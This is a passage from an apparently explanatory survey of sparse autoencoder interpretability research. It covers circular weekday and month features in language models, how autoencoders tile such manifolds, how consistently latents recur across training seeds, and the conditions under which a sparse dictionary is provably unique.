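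The weekdays are harder to classify. If they are seven equally likely points evenly spaced around a circle, they aren't separable, because at every rotation one coordinate gives information about the other. Whether they are a mixture depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. On the looser reading, satisfying the formula is enough, and the weekdays satisfy it if b measures the distance from a line through Monday and Tuesday, since that line holds 2/7 of the probability. The same reasoning would make any finite set of points reducible. On the stricter reading, a and b can never be active together, so every day would have to lie on one of two perpendicular lines. Two lines meet a circle in at most four points, so the seven days can't split this way, and the weekday circle is irreducible only on this reading.

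### Measuring how close a feature comes to splitting

Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each condition with an index:

S(f) = the minimum, over all rotations, of I(a; b)

M(f) = the maximum, over all v and c, of P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²])

The separability index S uses the mutual information I, the number of bits of information that one group provides about the other. S is zero if the groups are independent at some rotation. The mixture index M is the largest share of the points that a thin band can hold. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. A high S and a low M suggest an irreducible feature.

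Seven exact points on a circle have an S of 1.95 bits and an M of 29%, while an unbroken ring has an M of about 22%. In their tests on synthetic shapes, Engels and colleagues judge a shape with 64% of its points in the band to be a likely mixture and a shape with 18% to be an unlikely one. They set no cut-off and concede that the indices give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

They also compute the indices only on two-dimensional projections, which can mislead. If a model gave each day its own perpendicular direction, as in the dog-breed example, the feature would be reducible, yet some projection onto a plane would still show a perfect heptagon. But calendar order around the circle would then be no more likely than any other order. The days do appear in calendar order, which is evidence of real circular structure.

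### How the circles came to light

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE latents. They expected an SAE to cover an irreducible plane with many similar directions, since using two latents would require both to fire on nearly every input. They sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations from each cluster's latents alone and looked at the main dimensions of the result.

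Three clusters showed circles in the right order, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present. Because this strength changes the circle's radius, the full shape is closer to a cone. Of all 1,000 clusters ranked by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. In a second ranking based on the same two indices, the months fell to 105th. The indices narrow the search, but a person still has to recognise the circles.

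The same approach recovered the days and months in the language model Mistral 7B. There, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

### Testing whether the model uses the circle

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. GPT-2 has the weekday circle, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, about as many as expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B got 29 right and Mistral 7B got 31. On the 144 equivalent questions about months, Llama got 143 right and Mistral got 125.

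Engels and colleagues intervened on the two larger models. They located the plane of the circle, moved the activation to the position of a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. They checked whether the model answered as if the question had named the new day. In early layers, the intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activation with one from a question about the new day. When they moved the activation to points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

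Intervening on the plane found by clustering latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the intervention shifted the model's scores by 2.01 in favour of the new answer, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the weekday questions. When both layer-8 planes were applied at layer 6, the clustered plane still shifted the scores by 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. The clustered plane therefore seems to be more than an artefact of one layer or one set of questions.

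These results show that the plane carries enough information for the task, but not that the model computes by rotating around the circle. It could also use the plane as seven separate positions. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on interventions, under which a plane is reducible if it can be split without changing the model's output. They chose the statistical definition because the intervention-based one requires a particular set of prompts and so can't guide an open-ended search.

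### A ring or seven separate points

If the weekday circle represents time continuously, points between two days should represent times between them. Engels and colleagues found that putting "very early on" before a day's name moved Mistral's activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same length outside the plane, along a direction from "late" to "early", changed it by more than an hour.

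Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation at an early layer around the circle in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days instead of filling the gap between them, and it moved inwards as the odds became more even. The evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, although weekdays are already discrete, and a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

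This makes the weekdays a weaker argument against SAEs. If the model has seven states and nothing in between, one latent per day is a natural way to divide the circle. The latents would still omit the order of the days, which matters if the model uses that order for date arithmetic. But Gupta and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which a model represents cyclic concepts in a circle but doesn't use the circle to compute.

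### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Since a single direction has no second coordinate to split off, the "Einstein" latent counts as irreducible under the definition of Engels and colleagues, although a meta-SAE divides it. The statistical test depends on how coordinates vary across inputs, while the meta-SAE test uses only decoder directions and no inputs at all. They can give opposite answers:

| Object | How coordinates vary across inputs | Whether directions are sums of others |
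|---|---|---|
| "Einstein" latent | Irreducible, as any single direction is | Divides into several parts |
| Plane with independent "blue" and "square" | Reducible | Neither direction needs to divide |
| Weekday circle | Irreducible on the strict reading | Each day is a sum of its neighbours |

Researchers could apply the statistical test to Einstein in the plane that contains "German" and "scientist". In texts about Einstein, the two appear in fixed proportions, so the points lie along one line and there is nothing to split. Across all texts, the two often appear separately, so many points lie on one axis or the other and their distribution is close to a mixture.

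The meta-SAE results are therefore evidence against canonicity only if "irreducible" means that a feature can't be written as a sum of other directions. Every SAE latent automatically meets the statistical definition, so meeting it doesn't show that a latent is a basic unit. The circles support a separate objection, that a latent such as one for Tuesday may be only part of a unit.

Neither objection rules out canonical units of another kind. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of many irreducible features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace and nearly perpendicular to the others. A plane stays the same whichever pair of axes describes it, so a list of subspaces could be unique even if a list of directions isn't. Finding the subspaces still depends on the researcher's choices, such as the similarity threshold for clustering latents. In Mistral, the weekday cluster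 appeared only at intermediate thresholds, because low ones merged all the latents into one cluster and high ones left each latent on its own.

### How an SAE covers a circle

An SAE has only single directions to work with, but it can represent a circle in more than one way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish capture from tiling. (A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape such as a circle or the surface of a sphere.) An SAE captures a shape if one small group G of latents reconstructs every point x on it to within a small error:

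‖x − Σ f_i(x)·d_i‖ ≤ ε, summing over the latents i in G

The number of latents in the group cannot exceed the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the shape, which is two for a circle.

For example, suppose the offset is (−1, −1) and the decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A point (x, y) on the unit circle then has activations x + 1 and y + 1, which are never negative, and the reconstruction is exact. The two latents work as coordinates, and neither stands for a particular part of the circle.

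In tiling, each latent covers one part of the shape. Suppose *N* latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle and only the closest one fires. For a point at an angle φ from the closest direction, the best reconstruction leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Averaged over the circle, the error is 1/2 − (*N*/4π)·sin(2π/*N*):

| Latents | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity of neighbours |
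|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.97 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The error falls with every added latent, and L0 is always 1. The circle gives no reason to prefer eight pieces to 24. Their placement is also arbitrary, because rotating all the directions by the same angle changes neither the error nor L0. If the directions of two eight-latent SAEs are offset by half a piece, each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its two closest counterparts but shares only half of its inputs with each. A similarity threshold of 0.7 would still match these latents.

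Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained a ten-latent SAE on points from a circle. The latents spread out around the circle, with "no natural/canonical choice of feature directions". The team then trained a 64-latent SAE on two circles in perpendicular planes. Almost every live latent lay in one plane or the other, and clustering the latents recovered both circles, even though the directions within each plane were arbitrary.

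Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined shapes for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. For each shape, they chose latents one at a time according to how much variance each explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the group had more latents than the shape had dimensions, so the SAEs hadn't captured the shapes compactly. Several latents also covered the same region of a shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. For the concept of years, many SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

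Decoder directions from different SAEs matched only weakly. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs' activations on points from one shape, the encoded positions of each point matched closely. The researchers suggest that having many equally good ways to tile the same shape could explain why dictionaries look unstable.

One way to find latents that belong to the same shape is to model which pairs tend to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. This separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures better than the cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues used. However, the comparison involved only three latents per shape, and Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training a workaround.

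### When pieces crowd out other features

The more latents an SAE uses on a common shape, the fewer it has for rarer features. Suppose the circle appears in a tenth of the inputs. By the formula above, going from eight pieces to nine lowers the average error by about 0.001. Ignoring sparsity, a latent for a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the error that much only if the feature appears at least once in 1,000 inputs. Even a 49th piece lowers the error more than a latent for a feature that appears less than once in about 170,000 inputs.

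Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, generalise this trade-off. If feature *i* appears with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the SAE minimises

Σ pᵢ·L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = *N*

They assume that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as *i* to the power −(1 + α), and that the loss on each feature falls as *n* to the power −β, where *n* is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size, *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as *N* to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α), so the ratio of features to latents falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, but it took most of the latents, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

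Real SAEs may or may not be in this situation. Michaud and colleagues tentatively estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope SAEs. They measured a β of about 0.05 for the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. With that β and an α of 0.5, an SAE with ten times as many latents would capture only about five times as many features.

But those points all lay at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, and the cone-shaped weekday clusters support this view. The dilution in Llama suggests that trained SAEs often use more latents than this, though Bhalla and colleagues didn't measure whether the SAEs missed rarer features as a result.

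Michaud and colleagues also looked for latents pointing in nearly the same direction in the Gemma Scope SAEs, and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. This is evidence against very fine tiling of simple shapes, but it is little evidence about coarser tiling, because latents evenly spaced around a circle have neighbours above 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them.

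### Are most features one-dimensional?

The search by Engels and colleagues gives some support to the view that most features are one-dimensional, even if some are circular. They manually inspected about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral and found only a handful of clear circles. They don't know whether multidimensional features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them. Their clustering relied on similar decoder directions, but latents for the same shape can have very different directions, like the two perpendicular latents that capture a circle in the example above.

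A second argument is that a model may be able to fit fewer features into its activations if each has more dimensions. Engels and colleagues prove that exponentially many nearly perpendicular subspaces can fit, but the number they can guarantee falls quickly as the subspaces gain dimensions. If that number is close to the true limit, a model can fit many more features by representing each in as few dimensions as possible. The proven upper limit is far higher than the guaranteed number, so the benefit may be small.

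Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, describe manifolds as ubiquitous. Their evidence is nine concepts, most of which they chose because the values vary along a scale or a cycle, so it can't show what share of all features are manifolds. They describe five of the nine, including temperature and age, as lines or one-dimensional. Being one-dimensional doesn't make these five ordinary SAE features, because a curved line can pass through many directions.

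If a model uses even one irreducible plane, a list of separate directions cannot be canonical for the whole model. But if such planes are rare, most of the list could still be sound in practice, and researchers could treat the exceptions as groups of latents.

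## Uniqueness: do different training runs find the same latents?

If most of an SAE's latents correspond to units of the model, a second training run should find most of them again. Each run starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed, which has nothing to do with the model, so a canonical set of latents can't depend on the seed. To test this, researchers need a rule for deciding when latents in two SAEs are the same.

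### What counts as the same latent

Two latents can be alike in the direction they add to the reconstruction, in when they fire, or in their effect on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues write each kind of similarity as a cosine. For latents *j* and *k*, with activations f and decoder directions d of length 1:

Direction: d_j·d_k

Firing: E[f_j·f_k] / √(E[f_j²]·E[f_k²])

Effect: E[e_j·e_k] / √(E[‖e_j‖²]·E[‖e_k‖²])

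Here E is the average over inputs, and e is the change in the model's output when researchers remove the latent's contribution. The firing similarity is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.

Two latents can match perfectly in firing but not at all in direction, or the reverse, even when the reconstruction is exact. Suppose every activation vector is z·(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular and only the strength z varies. Latents with directions g₁ and g₂ both fire at strength z, so their firing similarity is 1 and their direction similarity is 0. Now suppose every activation vector is z·g, and two latents both have direction g, but one fires only when z is at most 2 and the other only when z is larger. Their direction similarity is 1, but they never fire together.

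A standard encoder couldn't produce the reverse case exactly, because the number it computes for each latent changes linearly with z. It could if another direction marked the context. One latent could then fire on g in scientific text and the other on g everywhere else.

Similarity of effect depends on the rest of the network. If the later layers were linear, it would equal the firing similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after those layers transform them. Two latents with almost the same direction can then have opposite effects. For example, if u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, u + 0.1·v and u − 0.1·v have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their effects are opposite if the later layers respond only to v.

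In practice, direction is a better guide than these examples suggest. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and matched latents across seeds by decoder direction (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*). The median correlation between activations was 0.90 for reliably matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the same latents' second-best matches. This supports using decoder directions to compare seeds, but it doesn't show whether matched latents have similar effects.

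### Pairing up two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so researchers must also decide which latents to compare. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in the other, and several latents may share the same match. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently.

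Suppose one SAE has latents A and B, the other has C and D, and their cosine similarities are:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose one training run has latents A and B, another has C and D, and the similarities are 0.9 for A and C, 0.3 for A and D, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.1 for B and D. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with C, for an average similarity of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A with D and B with C, because that gives a higher total similarity (0.3 + 0.8) than pairing A with C and B with D (0.9 + 0.1), and the average drops to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching finds a counterpart for both A and B, while one-to-one matching finds one only for B.

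One-to-one matching is stricter about splitting than nearest-neighbour matching, because three narrow latents can't all match the same broad one. The choice makes little difference on real SAEs, though. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) found that one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm pairs most latents with their nearest neighbours anyway.

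A larger difference comes from how researchers turn the pairs into a score. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores: the average similarity of nearest neighbours, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a similarity above 0.7, and the share that pass a stricter test. To pass, a latent must have the same one-to-one counterpart by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with both similarities above 0.7.

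### Why the published figures differ so much

Paulo and Belrose introduced the strict test, training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

Some of the other latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. A single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run finds. Adding runs reduces the share of orphans only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some orphans would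 remain however many runs they added.

Song and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion with a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, also on Pythia 160M. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found on GPT-2 that a latent has a counterpart in another run about 75% of the time. These figures don't measure the same thing:

| Source and model | Latents | What the score measures | Score |
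|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share that pass the strict test | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 33,000 | Share that pass the strict test | 42% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 160M | 16,000 | Average similarity of one-to-one pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,000 | Share with a decoder match of at least 0.7 | 75% |

Two SAEs would have an average similarity of 0.80 if every pair of latents had a similarity of 0.80, or if three quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.2. The average alone therefore doesn't show what share of latents agree. Song and colleagues also found that 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Together with the average, this implies that between about half and 83% of the pairs were above 0.7.

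That is still more than 42% for the same model, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, reconstructed a different part of the model, and didn't require the encoders to agree for a match. They also tried several settings for each SAE design and kept the settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows what careful tuning can achieve, and a researcher who doesn't tune for agreement may get a result more like Paulo and Belrose's.

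Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between training runs falls as the dictionary grows, whereas the conjecture about unlimited dictionaries would suggest the opposite. This may be partly because larger dictionaries have more latents for rare properties. In the SAEs of Song and colleagues, matched latents that fired fewer than about two times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times.

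The studies also disagree on which SAE design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across training runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. Dead latents may explain some of this disagreement. Training does little to move a latent that never fires towards a common direction, so including such latents lowers the average agreement. The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues had many latents that fired rarely, and these contributed little to the score.

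Small ReLU dictionaries agree most across training runs. Paulo and Belrose attribute high agreement, such as the 94% that Leask and colleagues found on GPT-2, to smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate of agreement between large TopK dictionaries.

### How often one latent comes back

An overall score can't show whether every latent is somewhat unreliable or whether some are reliable and others aren't. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each input. The runs differed only in their initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

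reappearance rate = number of runs with a match / 95

They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% fell in between. The overall average of 75% implies that the latents in this middle group reappeared in roughly 60% of runs on average. A researcher who trained two SAEs and kept only the latents found in both would therefore keep many from the middle group.

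Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones. They also tend to respond to spelling. Typical explanations mention words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran", whereas stable latents respond to phrases such as "so as to" or to reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. In a test with 100 latents, GPT-5 classified them as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

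Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by removing random stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions. Removing the stable ones did much more damage. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so they would hardly reflect the effect of an unstable latent that matters a great deal on a few inputs.

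### A shared region without shared directions

SAEs from different training runs seem to place their unstable latents in the same region of activation space but divide that region into different directions, much as SAEs can divide a circle at arbitrary points. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main dimensions of one SAE's unstable latents covered a second SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own main dimensions did.

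A test with synthetic data shows that this can happen. The data contained 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly each time, but recovered latents for the other 20 in only about a quarter of runs. The plane itself was much easier to reproduce than the directions within it.

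For GPT-2, the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents effectively span 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Stable latents span about 80%. We learn little about what an unstable latent represents from knowing that it lies in such a large region. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that ambiguity within a shared region may not explain every unstable latent.

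Lim and colleagues found that more crowded latents were more likely to reappear in another training run, which fits this account less well. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding was the best single predictor of whether a latent would reappear. Ranking latents by crowding placed a random stable latent above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. The researchers had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave room for different choices of direction.

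The matched latents in the most crowded regions also fired together most reliably, with a median correlation of 0.95. Most of them therefore seem to be real counterparts, rather than directions that passed the 0.7 threshold only because the region was crowded. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to cover. With six statistics from one run, including crowding, they could predict stability almost as well on larger Pythia models as on the model they started with, so stability can be estimated without training extra SAEs.

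### Sparsity and SAE design

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison for other designs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same number of latents:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
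| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The ReLU design is by far the most stable but has the lowest explained variance. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels, also gives up some accuracy for stability. But greater stability doesn't always mean lower accuracy. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK with an L0 of 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

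Training runs of TopK SAEs agree less when more latents can be active on each input. This may be because a looser sparsity constraint does less to favor one dictionary over another. In the extreme case, where an SAE could use as many latents on each input as the activation space has dimensions, many different dictionaries would reconstruct every input exactly and so have the same loss.

Lim and colleagues' results on Pythia-70M come close to this extreme, because the model's activation space has only 512 dimensions. They call a latent stable if it has a match in both of two other runs. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active per input and 56% when 128 were active, but only 3% when 256 were active. Most latents in the 256-active runs hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

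In Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between runs fell when L0, set by *k*, was too low as well as when it was too high. They suggest using this agreement to choose *k*, because a larger *k* always gives lower reconstruction error.

### More data and different data

With more training data, SAEs learn more of the same latents even after their reconstructions have nearly stopped improving, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have stabilized. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens gave almost as good a reconstruction as training on 500 million, but only 2% of latents passed a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed.

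More training data probably would not eliminate the disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main TopK design on up to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising, but ever more slowly.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a run on part of the data and a run on all of it converge on the same latents under four conditions. Both runs must use the same objective, the sample must be large enough for its average loss to approach the true average, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. The fourth condition is that every solution with the lowest loss has the same latents, apart from their order. This condition assumes the best dictionary is unique, so the theorem can't be used to show that it is.

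Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima where training can stop. If one minimum is better than the rest, a better training method could lead every run to the same dictionary. But if many are equally good, the objective itself does not determine a unique dictionary, and no amount of training would change that.

In the main seed experiments of Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, every run trains on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes latents easier to match, so runs on separately collected text might agree less. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding by Cho and colleagues (2025) that SAEs agree more across seeds when trained on text generated by the model they are meant to explain.

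### Attempts to make runs agree

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 to make dictionaries more stable. Their method clusters the activations and requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. The idea is that directions tied to the data should vary less between training runs than directions that training can place anywhere.

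*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that the reported stability comes from how the runs were initialised. Every run started with its decoder directions set to the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Their agreement after training showed only that they hadn't moved far apart. The paper distinguishes this from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points move towards the same dictionary.

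They tested for stabilisation with TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, using the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run. With the shared starting point, the distance between archetypal SAEs stayed at zero throughout. With random starting points, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

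Brzozowski and Chung also found that the usual measure can exaggerate agreement between dictionaries. If the average activation is far from zero, all the cluster centres lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, so dictionaries that stay near those centres look similar regardless of what they have learned. On Pythia 160M, the average cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.36, and subtracting the average activation reduced it to almost zero.

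Shared seeds may affect other results too. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs is weaker evidence than it would be if their seeds differed.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, offer a different remedy that links each latent's encoder and decoder. It requires the latent's encoder row, multiplied by its decoder direction d, to equal 1. Training adjusts a free vector a, from which the method computes the encoder row:

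encoder row = a + ((1 − a·d)/‖d‖²)·d

In the simplest case, an input contains only that latent's direction, with strength *s*, so the input is s·d. The constraint then ensures that the encoder returns exactly *s* if the offsets are zero. The repaired encoder in the first section's two-dimensional example also meets this constraint. In an ordinary SAE, many latents have almost perpendicular encoder and decoder directions, and these latents tend to be hard to interpret.

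On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents agreed more closely across seeds with aligned training than without it, from early in training onwards. The aligned SAEs also had better reconstructions and almost no dead latents. Some of the gain in agreement may come from having fewer dead latents rather than from finding the same live ones more often. The tests so far cover two small models.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to stabilise the dictionary after training. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. On other benchmarks, its explanations were slightly better, but it did slightly worse at removing unwanted information.

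A dictionary built from latents chosen at random from the pool also explained about as much variance after the brief training. This suggests that several quite different dictionaries can reach nearly the same loss, and that runs don't disagree only because they get stuck in poor solutions. The brief training also moved some of the selected latents towards less reproducible directions, so those directions must help with reconstruction even though different runs find different ones.

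### Does agreement show that a latent is real?

Agreement between runs can come from the model or from the training text, SAE design and loss that the runs usually share. A flaw in the text, design or loss can lead every run to the same mistake. For example, absorption could leave the same gap in every run's "starts with S" latent. The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 were the most stable and the least accurate, so high stability doesn't show that an SAE describes the activations better.

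Some methods explicitly train SAEs to learn similar latents. Marks and colleagues (2024) train two SAEs side by side and penalize differences between them. A latent that both SAEs learn is therefore partly a product of the penalty. Testing whether it also appears without the penalty would require a third SAE, trained separately.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. These SAEs had few stable latents and many unstable ones over a wide range of matching thresholds. The stability they found on the trained model therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, and isn't just a result of the SAE design or of feeding every run the same text. The control doesn't rule out biases, such as absorption, that appear only when the activations have structure.

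Training runs can also disagree when they have found the right features. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 known features. The known features had close matches in each dictionary, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the dictionaries matched each other less well, at 0.77. Each SAE had twice as many latents as there were features, so different runs could use the spare latents differently. A low score between runs may therefore mean that the dictionary is too large, rather than that the model lacks definite features.

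The evidence is clearer for whole dictionaries, since a canonical set can't include latents that depend on the seed, and large TopK dictionaries contain many of them. Individual latents that are stable across seeds could still be units of the model. Researchers could test these further by also varying the SAE design, training text and sparsity level, because a latent produced by the bias of one particular loss would be less likely to reappear under all of those changes.

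## When a sparse dictionary is provably unique

Neither agreement nor disagreement between training runs shows whether the activations have a single best sparse description. For data that really are sparse sums of fixed directions, dictionary learning theory gives conditions under which the directions are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to reordering and rescaling.

### What identifiability requires

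Suppose every activation vector is x = D·z. The columns of D are M unit-length directions, one per feature, and z lists the features' strengths, at most K of which are above zero. Because M exceeds the number of dimensions, infinitely many z produce the same x even when D is known, and only the sparsity limit K can single one out.

Two codes with at most K active features each differ by a vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries. If both produced the same x, D·v would be zero. The lower restricted isometry property rules this out. For some fixed γ above zero, it requires

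‖D·v‖ ≥ γ·‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

This condition requires that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 satisfy it with γ = 0.71, but at a similarity of 0.98, γ drops to 0.14. A dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" fails the condition when K is 2 or more, because "blue" plus "square" minus √2 times "blue square" is zero.

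A model can satisfy the property and still have far more features than dimensions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that random directions satisfy it with high probability, and that the number of dimensions required grows only logarithmically with M.

Determining D as well as z also requires data in which the features appear in enough combinations. Peng and colleagues call the codes K-rich if, for every set of K features, the strengths at which they appear don't all lie on a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. For K = 2, this means that each pair of features must appear in infinitely many ratios.

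Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), Hillar and Sommer (2015), and Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) proved that a sparse dictionary is unique if the codes are sufficiently rich. But their proofs cover only dictionaries with exactly M directions and at most K of them active at once, and nobody who trains an SAE knows M or K.

### Competing dictionaries of other sizes

Peng and colleagues extend the comparison to dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that a model's activations are exactly D·z, where the dictionary D has the lower restricted isometry property, and call D's M features atomic. If the codes z are K-rich, any other dictionary that has this property and describes every activation exactly must use at least K latents on some input. If it has fewer than M latents, it must use at least 2K on some input. If it has exactly M latents and never uses more than K, it is the atomic dictionary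 in a different order.

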